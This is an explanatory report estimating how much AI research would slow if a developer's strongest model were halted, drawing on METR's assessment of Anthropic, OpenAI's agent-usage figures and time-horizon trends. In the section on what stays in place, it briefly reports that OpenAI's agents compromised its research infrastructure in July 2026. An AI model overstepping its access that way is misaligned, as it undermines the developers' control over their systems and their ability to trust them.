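# How fast AI research continues after a developer's strongest model is stopped

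## What a halt stops and what it leaves running

The companies that develop the most capable AI models use them in their own research. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, both use their current models for a growing share of the work of developing the next ones. A government or a worried developer could stop the current model with a *halt*, which is an order or decision that ends the use of a trained model, including its use by the developer's own staff.

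The *stopped model* is usually the developer's strongest. Its users need a *fallback model*, which may be the stopped model's predecessor, a rival's paid model, or an *open-weight* model. An open-weight model's parameters are public, so anyone with enough hardware can run it and nobody can recall it. How much research slows depends on how much better the stopped model was than the fallback, and on how much of the work needed a model that good.

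### What agents do and what people do

An *agent* is a model that works through a task by itself, for example by writing a program, running it, reading the error message and trying again. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into four stages, and agents can take part in each. First, researchers come up with ideas and rank them. Next, they design experiments, which involves writing and debugging code and collecting data. Then they run the experiments, sometimes across many machines that someone has to watch for signs of failure. Finally, they analyse the results.

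*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) sorts the text that OpenAI's coding agents produced between January and August by type of work. In January, most of it was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and the monitoring of runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction. Volume of text is a crude measure, since a decision can take one sentence and a program thousands of lines. But OpenAI also states that people still choose what to work on and which findings to follow up, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

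A smaller sign of the change is that attendance fell during 2026 at the office hours several OpenAI teams held for researchers with broken experiments. One team has stopped holding them.

Agents still need supervision. In the six months before OpenAI's September publication, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports from OpenAI's later figures that agents are good at watching training runs but poor at core engineering code. According to *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026), OpenAI staff complained in interviews about the agents' research judgment and about "AI slop". The same staff credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that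 Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped to generate key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The division of work between agents and people therefore changed within a single model generation, and a halt later in the year would have removed help with ideas as well as code.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes an index of how much of the company's AI research Claude carries out, weighted by human working time. In August 2026 Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad instruction while a person supervises. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Claude did none of the measured work with full autonomy but was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of it. Anthropic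 drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records, Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind, and a separate Claude grader assigned the levels. Because Anthropic used its own model to grade that model's importance, the evidence for the exact percentages is weak, but the increase over six months is large enough that a good deal of grading error would not explain it away.

### The scale at OpenAI

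In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation ran 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of one agent's running time. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* calculates that agents ran for 24.8 hours for each eight-hour day a person worked. Before June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people worked. By October, the average had reached 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, and more than two-thirds of researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents running at once.

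These are hours of running time. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described the August figure as more than three days of research output for each human day. That goes too far, because an agent that spends six hours on a dead end adds six hours to the count.

Spending rose faster than running time. In mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 a day of inference (running a trained model), valued at OpenAI's list price for outside customers. The Rundown AI reports that the median was $2,400 in October. This fourfold growth in about two months fits Emberson's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that median use in the research department was already 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025. The top tenth of researchers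 each used more than $7,000 a day in August, and Udinmwen puts the heaviest users at $23,000.

The total hours that agents work can't be used to estimate how much a halt would stop, because they don't separate tasks that only the newest model can finish from work that last spring's model could do just as well. A halt on the newest model would barely affect the second kind. OpenAI's survey of 101 staff is slightly more relevant. According to The Rundown AI, the median respondent would, in a hypothetical trade, give up 40% of the team in return for three months with frontier agents. That is a lot to give up, but the question was about frontier agents in general, and a halt would remove only the difference between the best agent and the next best.

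OpenAI warns against inferring the pace of progress from its usage figures. As agents take over the easier tasks, researchers spend more of their time on tasks that are hard to automate, and those tasks determine how fast the work advances. Computing power also limits progress. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but the company's supply of chips had also grown a great deal since 2025, so the increase cannot be attributed to agents alone.

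### What stays in place

A halt on one trained model doesn't stop the staff from working or using what they learned from it. The code the model wrote still runs, as do the data pipelines and tests it built. The developer's older models remain available unless the order covers them too, and outside vendors still sell access to their own models.

The developer also keeps its chips. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 went to experiments that support further development, rather than to final training runs or serving customers. This *experiment compute* is as useful the day after a halt as the day before. A halt even adds to it by freeing the chips that ran the stopped model.

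OpenAI restricted its own research twice in the summer of 2026, with different effects. In July, after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down the container service, the software environment in which training takes place. The shutdown disrupted work on many models, and computing power used for reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) dropped sharply while teams rearranged their work. In August, OpenAI restricted a single model, GPT-6 Astra, to higher-security research environments because early evidence suggested it might have critical hacking ability. Researchers moved most of the freed chips to other models within a week.

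Neither step was a full halt, and the August case shows only one of the two effects a full halt would have. Staff use a developer's strongest model as a tool that writes code and watches runs. They also do research on the model itself, which they continue to train, test and modify. The August chip figures cover only this second use. They measure the computing power that went into training runs and experiments on Astra, not how much slower the staff worked if they had less of its help. A full halt ends both uses, and losing the tool affects every project at the developer, including those unrelated to the stopped model.

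The stopped model may also be one that the public has never seen, because developers use models internally before releasing them and never release some of them. Kahn dates the start of GPT-6 Astra's release to early September, so the August restrictions applied to a model that outsiders could not yet try. In October OpenAI published mathematical results from another internal model. The effects of halting an unreleased model are hard to judge from outside, because comparing it with its fallback requires the developer's cooperation. Even invited examiners may have limited access. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying research at Anthropic, but Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October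 2026* (2026) that Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

### Three situations and two measures

Estimating the effect of a halt involves three situations: researchers have the strongest model, they use a fallback while the halt is in force, or they have no AI help. A halt on a single model moves a developer from the first situation to the second, so its effect is the difference between those two. People who argue about halts often compare only the first and the third, which measures the value of AI to research as a whole.

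Speed here means the pace of overall AI progress, with the pace in the absence of AI help set at 1. *Residual speed* is the pace after the halt, with the fallback in use. The *retained share* is the part of the AI-caused speedup that survives:

retained share = (residual speed − 1) ÷ (speed before the halt − 1)

If AI progress runs at speed 2 with the strongest model (close to METR's estimate for Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks) and at 1.5 with the fallback, the retained share of the speedup is 0.5 ÷ 1, or one half. The table shows the same case in calendar time.

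| Situation | Speed | Time to make a year's worth of unaided progress |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest model in use | 2 | 6 months |
| Fallback in use | 1.5 | 8 months |
| No AI help | 1 | 12 months |

The halt in this example delays the work by two months. It can be made to sound severe by saying that it removed half of the speedup from AI, or mild by saying that research still ran at three-quarters of its former speed or that AI still saved two-thirds as much time as before. All three statements are correct, so a percentage means little unless the reader knows what it is a percentage of. The share of the speedup that remains also doesn't show how large the speedup was. A fall from 1.1 to 1.05 times the speed without AI also leaves half of the speedup, but hardly anyone would notice it.

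*Labour uplift* is how many times faster people would have to work, at everything they do, to match the help AI gives them. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, illustrates an uplift of ten by imagining every researcher in a bubble where ten days pass for each day outside. Progress would not be ten times faster, because testing ideas takes compute and the bubble contains no extra chips. Some AI progress also comes from training with more compute, which faster researchers do little to increase. A given labour uplift therefore speeds up progress by a much smaller factor, and a halt that halves the uplift does not halve the speed of progress.

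The baseline is the least certain part, because no leading developer does research without AI any more and so nobody can observe speed 1. METR used Anthropic's earlier pace instead. That pace already included some AI help, so the true unaided pace was probably a little lower and the true speedup a little higher. A developer that lost all AI tomorrow could run below speed 1 for a while, because, as Chan and colleagues point out, researchers who leave the hands-on work to AI may lose their detailed understanding of their own systems.

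An ordinary halt could cause a milder version of this, as staff move their projects to a fallback and learn what it gets wrong. The first weeks would then be slower than the following months, so residual speed is best understood as the pace after staff have adjusted.

### One developer or the whole field

Both measures can describe either the halted developer or the whole field, and the results can differ widely. Suppose the halted developer drops from 2 to 1.5 times the unaided pace while an equally advanced rival continues at 2. After six months, the rival has made 12 months' worth of unaided progress and the halted developer nine, so the halted developer is three months' worth behind. The best model in the world is still as good as it would have been without the halt. If the halted developer had been well ahead, the frontier would slow, but only until the rival caught up.

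How much a halt slows research depends largely on who was using the stopped model. Stopping an unreleased model slows only its developer, because no one else was using it. If the model was on general sale, it may also have been helping researchers at other companies. A halt that ends all use of it slows them too, by an amount that depends on how much better it was than whatever they switch to.

METR's estimate of roughly 2 for AI's effect on research covers only Anthropic, and Lorica notes that it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other developers. If the field has gained less from AI than Anthropic has, even a halt on every developer's strongest model would slow research less than Anthropic's figure suggests.

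## How much speed AI adds now, and so how much a halt could remove

Once staff have adjusted, a halt can't remove more speed than AI was adding. The best evidence on how much speed AI adds comes from a single developer, Anthropic, which let METR study its research from mid-August to the end of October 2026.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the study. They interviewed about 15 staff members and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a longer list of evidence from METR, which also includes Anthropic's own analyses of the speedup and its forecasts for a future model.

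METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were near 1.3 times or near 3 times. These figures apply to well-specified tasks, where a grader can tell whether the answer is right, and METR is unsure how closely they match progress on vaguer work. They also include acceleration from every cause, so AI's own contribution is smaller.

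The published part of the case rests mainly on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny reports METR's estimate that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval assumes one method of analysis, and other methods gave METR figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The newest models also get most of the questions on Anthropic's benchmarks right, which makes further improvement hard to measure.

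Mowshowitz notes that models Anthropic has not released raise the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in the system card (the document a developer publishes with a new model) for a recent version of Claude Haiku. The unreleased models make it hard to argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace, though one could still argue this from the public models alone. If that were true, a halt would have little lasting acceleration to undo.

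When METR includes other developers' models, its estimate is 1.4, which has two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make the later acceleration look larger than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make the comparison with rivals misleading. METR does not choose between these explanations, so 1.4 is weak evidence that the rest of the field has gained less from AI.

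Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it redacted key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. It told METR that it wanted to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal. The published analyses range from 1.1 to 2.9, which would support a figure of 2 only loosely, and METR's greater confidence comes from evidence it cannot show.

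METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member discussed a role at Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also notes that it could lose access to companies if it criticises redactions. These are reasons for some caution, but METR disclosed all of them, and its result was higher than some informed outsiders had expected. Mowshowitz recalls that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

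### Anthropic's own estimate

Anthropic had published its own estimate in August, in a report on the risks of its models. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic estimated in the public version that AI was making internal research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR also read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in that version was a speedup factor of just under 2. Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but wrote that a factor above 2 was plausible.

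METR also calculated its own speedup from the private figures, and got 1.97 using one of the company's main indicators. Brinsa reports that METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That seems right, since the difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in either number.

The wording matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a twofold speedup. According to Cotra, Anthropic reaches it when overall capabilities are advancing twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the cause is plausibly AI automating the research rather than growth in compute or other inputs. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

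In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Anthropic has reasons to shade its estimate in both directions. A figure of 2 or more would count towards its own safety threshold, which is a reason to estimate low. But a high figure might please investors, and *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the company planned to go public in November. METR agrees with Anthropic, but it worked from Anthropic's data, so its agreement adds only the judgment of people who don't work for the company.

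### Code counts, surveys and trials

Other evidence measures how much people get done rather than how fast the models improve. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day as they had a few years earlier. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality.

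Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated how much the eightfold increase in code speeds up research as a whole. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so research need not have sped up eightfold. Kwa assumed that a line of code in 2026 was as good and as concise as one written before 2025, and applied several standard economic models. All of them gave a labour uplift of more than 2 from coding agents alone. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion, and Claude has checked the mathematics but no second person has. The assumption about code quality is the obvious weak point, because the true uplift is lower if agents write longer code for the same job or code that soon has to be replaced.

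Even if Kwa is right, an uplift a little above 2 would not double the pace of AI progress. Cotra calculates that doubling the pace initially requires a labour uplift of 4 to 9. The required uplift may now be about 10, because faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner. Cotra notes that this fits informal reports from Anthropic staff, who put their own uplift at about 12.

An uplift of 10 is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's measurement that Claude led 26% of its research in August. Suppose this 26% took no staff time, and that Anthropic weighted the work by the hours people would have needed without help. To work ten times faster overall, staff would then have to do the other 74% more than seven times faster than before. This is possible, since Claude collaborates on most of that work, but it is a lot to expect from help that leaves a person in charge. Either the uplift is lower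 than 10 or Anthropic's index doesn't count much of what Claude contributes.

AI can speed up a single task far more than it speeds up research as a whole. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic tests each new model by asking it to make training code run faster. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast. No speedup in METR's assessment comes near a factor of 52, because speeding up such code is a small part of producing a better model.

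METR has long distrusted what people report about their own productivity. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) found that a survey of Anthropic staff provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR objected to the survey's sample size and to the coarseness and framing of the questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers.

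In May 2026, METR (2026) surveyed people about how AI had changed their work. The median estimates were that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2 and its speed by 3. METR had expected the speed estimate to be higher than the value estimate, and it gave tentative reasons to doubt the size of both. Respondents also estimated in retrospect that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025.

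A trial from the same period had a very different result. Between February and June 2025, METR had experienced open-source developers do tasks with and without AI, and AI made them about 20% slower. Afterwards, the developers thought it had saved them about 20% of their time. The trial involved different people doing different work, with tools that are now long out of date, so it can't be used to estimate the size of the speedup in 2026. But it shows that skilled people can be wrong even about whether AI is helping them.

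Starting in August 2025, METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools and a larger group. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why they consider the data unreliable. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. They probably gained the most from it, so the trial likely understated the speedup. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who signed up. It also could not measure working time properly when a developer ran several agents at once.

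Any trial that needs a group without AI will now run into the first of these problems. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids it by giving everyone AI and varying the model. Participants were randomly assigned Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script (a program that trains an existing model further) run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. The pilot doesn't measure how much AI adds in total, but comparing two models is closer to the situation after a halt than comparing AI with no AI.

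### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR's estimate of 2 includes everything that made Anthropic faster. METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls this substantially uncertain. Other factors probably played a larger part when the acceleration began in late 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. METR also found that AI, working entirely by itself, could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, so most of the gain must come from people working with AI.

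Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR's 80% is too high. If AI lets staff produce more ideas worth testing, a developer has a strong incentive to expand its experiment compute in proportion, because the extra ideas are useless until tested. Some of the acceleration then comes from the additional chips. Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's equation for combining labour and compute, which weights labour at 0.55 and compute at 0.45. Dividing the 80% by those weights attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to experiment compute. The other 20% is still attributed to whatever non-AI factors METR had in mind.

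Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the argument, lists the supporting evidence. METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but not experiment compute. One of the staff quotes is from a researcher held back only by "ideas & compute", no longer by code. METR also expected no significant shortage of experiment compute over the next twelve months, which Tadepalli takes to mean that Anthropic can add more.

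The argument depends on each additional unit of compute costing as much as the last, which Tadepalli concedes is probably false. To add compute, Anthropic has to buy new chips or take them away from training and paying customers, and both get more expensive as it adds more. With rising costs, the company would have added less compute, and AI's share of the credit would be larger. But by Tadepalli's calculation, as Barlark reports it, AI's share gets back to 80% only if the cost of an additional unit rises about 2.5 times with every doubling of compute. That increase is steep for a company that has kept expanding as fast as Anthropic.

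Anthropic may also have been slow to move chips to experiments. But for that to bring AI's share to 80%, the company would have to have made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year, which Tadepalli finds very hard to believe of a leading developer. The weights can also be challenged, and METR's figure would hold if labour had 90% of the weight and compute 10%. Tadepalli replies that, by Epoch AI's estimates, developers spend less on research staff than on the compute those staff use, which would be strange if compute mattered so little.

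A bigger weakness is that the argument infers the growth in experiment compute from Anthropic's incentives. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* shows that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, against $433 million in all of 2023. But steady growth, however fast, doesn't explain why progress sped up. Tadepalli's argument requires experiment compute to have grown faster after AI began to help than it did before, and total spending doesn't show whether it did, because it also includes training and serving customers. Compute allocation is one of the three measurements that Anthropic now proposes to share, and a series of these measurements would show whether the proportion used for experiments is rising.

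METR and Tadepalli may not disagree as much as it seems. If Anthropic bought chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, METR could reasonably credit AI with the speed those chips added. METR's reasons for the 80% are redacted, so nobody outside can tell whether it counted that way. Tadepalli's way of counting is more useful for estimating the effect of a halt, because the developer would still have the chips after stopping the model.

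### What would be left without AI

Suppose Anthropic now does research at twice its earlier pace, and that it lost all AI help tomorrow but kept its chips. On METR's split, AI accounts for 80% of the increase in pace, so the company would continue at 1.2 times its earlier pace. On Tadepalli's split, AI accounts for 44%, so it would continue at 1.56 times. Research that now takes 12 months would take 20 months in the first case and a little over 15 in the second.

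The table repeats the calculation for the low and high speeds that would not have surprised METR.

| Speed now (earlier pace = 1) | Speed without AI, METR's split | Loss of present speed | Speed without AI, Tadepalli's split | Loss of present speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.06 | 18% | 1.17 | 10% |
| 2 | 1.20 | 40% | 1.56 | 22% |
| 3 | 1.40 | 53% | 2.12 | 29% |

The most that any halt could reduce Anthropic's speed is therefore between a tenth and a little over half, with a central range of 22% to 40%. Uncertainty about the total acceleration affects this estimate about as much as the dispute over AI's share of that acceleration.

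This arithmetic assumes the percentages are parts of a sum, so removing one doesn't affect the others. If the factors multiply instead, as they do in the equation Tadepalli uses, a company at speed 2 would drop to about 1.15 on METR's split and 1.47 on Tadepalli's. These speeds are lower, but only slightly compared with the other uncertainties.

A more serious complication is that chips and ideas are each less useful without the other. If Anthropic expanded its experiment compute to keep up with researchers who had AI, researchers without AI might not produce enough good experiments to fill it. In the extreme case, where additional chips are useless without additional ideas, losing AI would also remove the speed the chips had added. Anthropic would then be back at about 1.2, as on METR's split, even if Tadepalli is right about the chips. The true figure is probably between 1.2 and 1.56, because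 researchers can get some use out of spare compute, for instance by running larger experiments or testing ideas they would otherwise have skipped.

METR's figure of 2 compares Anthropic's speed with its own past speed, but the company would now be faster than it was then even without AI. Using the figure as the speed before a halt therefore also requires correcting the baseline. Relative to the pace Anthropic could reach today without AI, its speed is 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7, using METR's split between AI and other factors, and 2 ÷ 1.56, or about 1.3, using Tadepalli's.

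Tadepalli concludes that the argument favours rules that restrict research compute. If chips account for a third of the acceleration, a limit on experiment compute could remove speed that a halt on models would not, and the limit would work whichever model researchers used.

The most speed a halt could remove is also likely to increase. AI's share of the acceleration has grown since late 2025, and METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that judgment. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data, in which Claude leads the company's internal research by mid-2027. If Todd is roughly right, a halt then could remove much more speed than one in late 2026.

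## How far apart successive models are

Researchers who switch from a stopped model to a fallback lose only the difference in ability between the two, called the *capability gap*. People often state this gap in months of progress. The nearest fallback is usually the stopped model's predecessor, and because the leading developers now release a better model every few months, the gap is often only a few months. How much ability a few months add depends on how ability is measured.

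### Time horizons

A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes half the time. METR times skilled people on a set of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and then has each model try the same tasks several times. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the horizon measures how hard a task is, and a model usually finishes several times faster than a person would. METR then fits a curve to each model's results:

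chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model has a 50% chance of completing a task exactly as long as its horizon.

METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the best models' time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. It puts the best public models' horizon at up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. At that doubling rate, a model four months older than one with a 27-hour horizon would have 46% of its horizon, or about 12.5 hours, and a model a year older would have about a tenth.

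Models now fall behind their successors faster than they used to. After enlarging its task set in January, METR (2026) estimated that time horizons had doubled about every 4.3 months since 2023. At that rate, a four-month-old model would have 53% of the newest model's time horizon. It would have about 65% under the slower trend since 2019, which was one doubling every six to seven months.

A four-month-old model with half the newer model's time horizon succeeds less often at every task length, but over most of the range the difference is around ten percentage points. The exact difference depends on β, which measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* estimates that Claude Opus 4.8 succeeds half the time on 20-hour tasks and 80% of the time on 2.8-hour tasks, which implies a β of about 0.7. With that value, on a task as long as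 the newer model's horizon, the newer model succeeds 50% of the time and the older one 37%. On a task a tenth as long, the rates are 83% and 75%.

Treating a ratio of horizons as a ratio of usefulness is also risky. In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) warns that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation. A model that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure will take a person longer to sort out.

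Equal multiples of a time horizon are not always equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models without METR's assumption that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. For tasks shorter than about 2 minutes or longer than about 30, METR's assumption was close to correct. The best models now have horizons well past 30 minutes, so this matters more for interpreting past progress than for comparing a current model with its predecessor.

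### Why single horizons are so uncertain

The horizon of any single model is far less certain than the trend, which comes from many models. METR's January note gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic announced in April 2026, METR's interval runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the task set it was then using.

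Most of the uncertainty in METR's time horizons comes from the choice of tasks. In March, METR (2026) found that the suite's roughly 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, left an uncertainty of about a factor of two in each direction. Reasonable alternatives to the fitted curve lowered recent models' horizons by up to 35%. The human times add error too, since one person's time on a task can easily be three times too long or too short. METR roughly guessed that correcting for this would cut the best models' horizons by about 30%, but it couldn't rule out anything from no cut to a 60% cut.

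A small share of tasks can considerably change a model's measured time horizon. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes on METR's full suite and 7 hours 11 minutes without the publicly available tasks, which make up about 15% of the total. Most other models' horizons changed by 5% to 10%. Opus 4.6's horizon is two and a half times January's figure for Opus 4.5 with the public tasks included, and one and a half times that figure without them. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR thought the high scores looked legitimate, so neither figure is clearly right.

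Errors partly cancel when METR compares two models on the same tasks, because the same tasks tend to be hard for both. But METR notes that the relative error bars are only a bit smaller, and that it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. Many successive models differ by not much more than that. *WeirdML Time Horizons* provides the estimates in the table, which cover the record-holders on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. An AI model predicted the human working times used here.

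| Model | Release | Horizon (95% interval) | Previous record as a share of this one |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | June 2025 | 11.8 hours (7.2 to 18.9) | 71% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 14.5 hours (8.6 to 24.1) | 81% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 22.3 hours (14.4 to 36.2) | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 30.6 hours (18.3 to 54.4) | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 37.7 hours (21.6 to 62.4) | 81% |

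Every interval in the table overlaps heavily with the one above it. Each previous record-holder had 65% to 81% of the new one's time horizon, and it often came from another company. Opus 4.6's horizon here is three times its horizon on METR's full suite, so a horizon in hours is hard to interpret without knowing which test produced it.

Estimates of the growth rate are much more reliable than estimates of each model's horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in how long the tasks take people through METR's whole analysis. No variation changed the doubling time by as much as 10%, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The check could not test whether METR had used stronger people on the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time. For a halt, multiplying the difference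 in age between two models by the trend's growth rate is therefore usually a better way to estimate the gap between them than comparing their measured horizons, unless one of the models departs from the trend, as Mythos Preview may have done.

### The jump to Mythos Preview

AECI, Anthropic's benchmark index, is less sensitive to a handful of tasks. Its points have no meaning by themselves, so people usually interpret a difference as the time it would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* does this for Mythos Preview. On Anthropic's graph, read by eye, Opus 4.6 scored about 153 in February 2026 and Mythos Preview about 161 in April. At the earlier rate of 15.5 points a year, that eight-point gain would have taken about six months.

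The eight months in the title come from Anthropic's fitted lines. If the trend changes slope at Opus 4.6, the rate rises from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, so two months of progress at the new rate would take 8.6 months at the old one. If it changes at Opus 4.5, the rate rises to only 28.8 points a year, a little under twice the old one. The steeper line is fitted to very few models, so it mostly describes the jump and does little to explain it.

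This step may not be typical. Mythos Preview probably belongs to a new class of model, larger than the Opus line, in which case part of the gain came from a one-off increase in size. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research and said that AI had not helped significantly with them, but it kept the details secret. The two-month interval is partly arbitrary, since Anthropic could have announced either model earlier or later. The index also includes Anthropic's internal benchmarks, which the company may have optimised for. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the old trend.

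The jump looks less exceptional next to later models, because the unreleased ones Mowshowitz cites continue the faster trend. At 28.8 points a year, eight points is a little over three months of progress. By that estimate, Mythos Preview arrived about a month early.

Opus 4.7 also shows that the newest remaining model can be much weaker than the stopped one even if the two are almost the same age. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* converts index scores into METR-style time horizons, using the relation between the two in earlier models. It estimates horizons of 15.4 hours for Opus 4.7, 20 hours for Opus 4.8 and 33.8 hours for Mythos Preview. By these estimates, a researcher who lost Mythos Preview and moved to Opus 4.7 would have kept 46% of the horizon, a setback of about four months on METR's current trend. Moving to Opus 4.8 instead would have been a setback of under three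 months. Going from Opus 4.8 back to Opus 4.7 would have shortened the horizon by less than a quarter.

These conversions are rough. The same article first put Mythos Preview at 40.3 hours, then lowered the figure after Anthropic published a new graph. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* got 87 hours by assuming that the horizon had kept pace with Anthropic's steepest line. That figure is well above the top of METR's interval for the early version, which suggests that the steepest line overstates the jump.

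### Success on delegated research at OpenAI

Benchmarks can only suggest what a model is worth to researchers. OpenAI has measured how often its agents finish tasks that its own researchers give them. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed these shares without human help:

| Estimated human effort | March 2026 | October 2026 |
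|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Seven months is longer than the usual gap between a model and its predecessor. If the rise was steady, agents from four months before October would have completed about a third of the shorter tasks and a little over a fifth of the longer ones. That would be a loss of about 13 percentage points in each band, the same as the loss calculated above from METR's curve for a task at the edge of a model's ability.

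Putting the two bands at three and six hours and solving for METR's curve gives OpenAI's agents a horizon of about 54 minutes in March and 2 hours 20 minutes in October, while public models score up to 27 hours on METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a similar comparison at 80% success and finds that horizons inferred from benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's.

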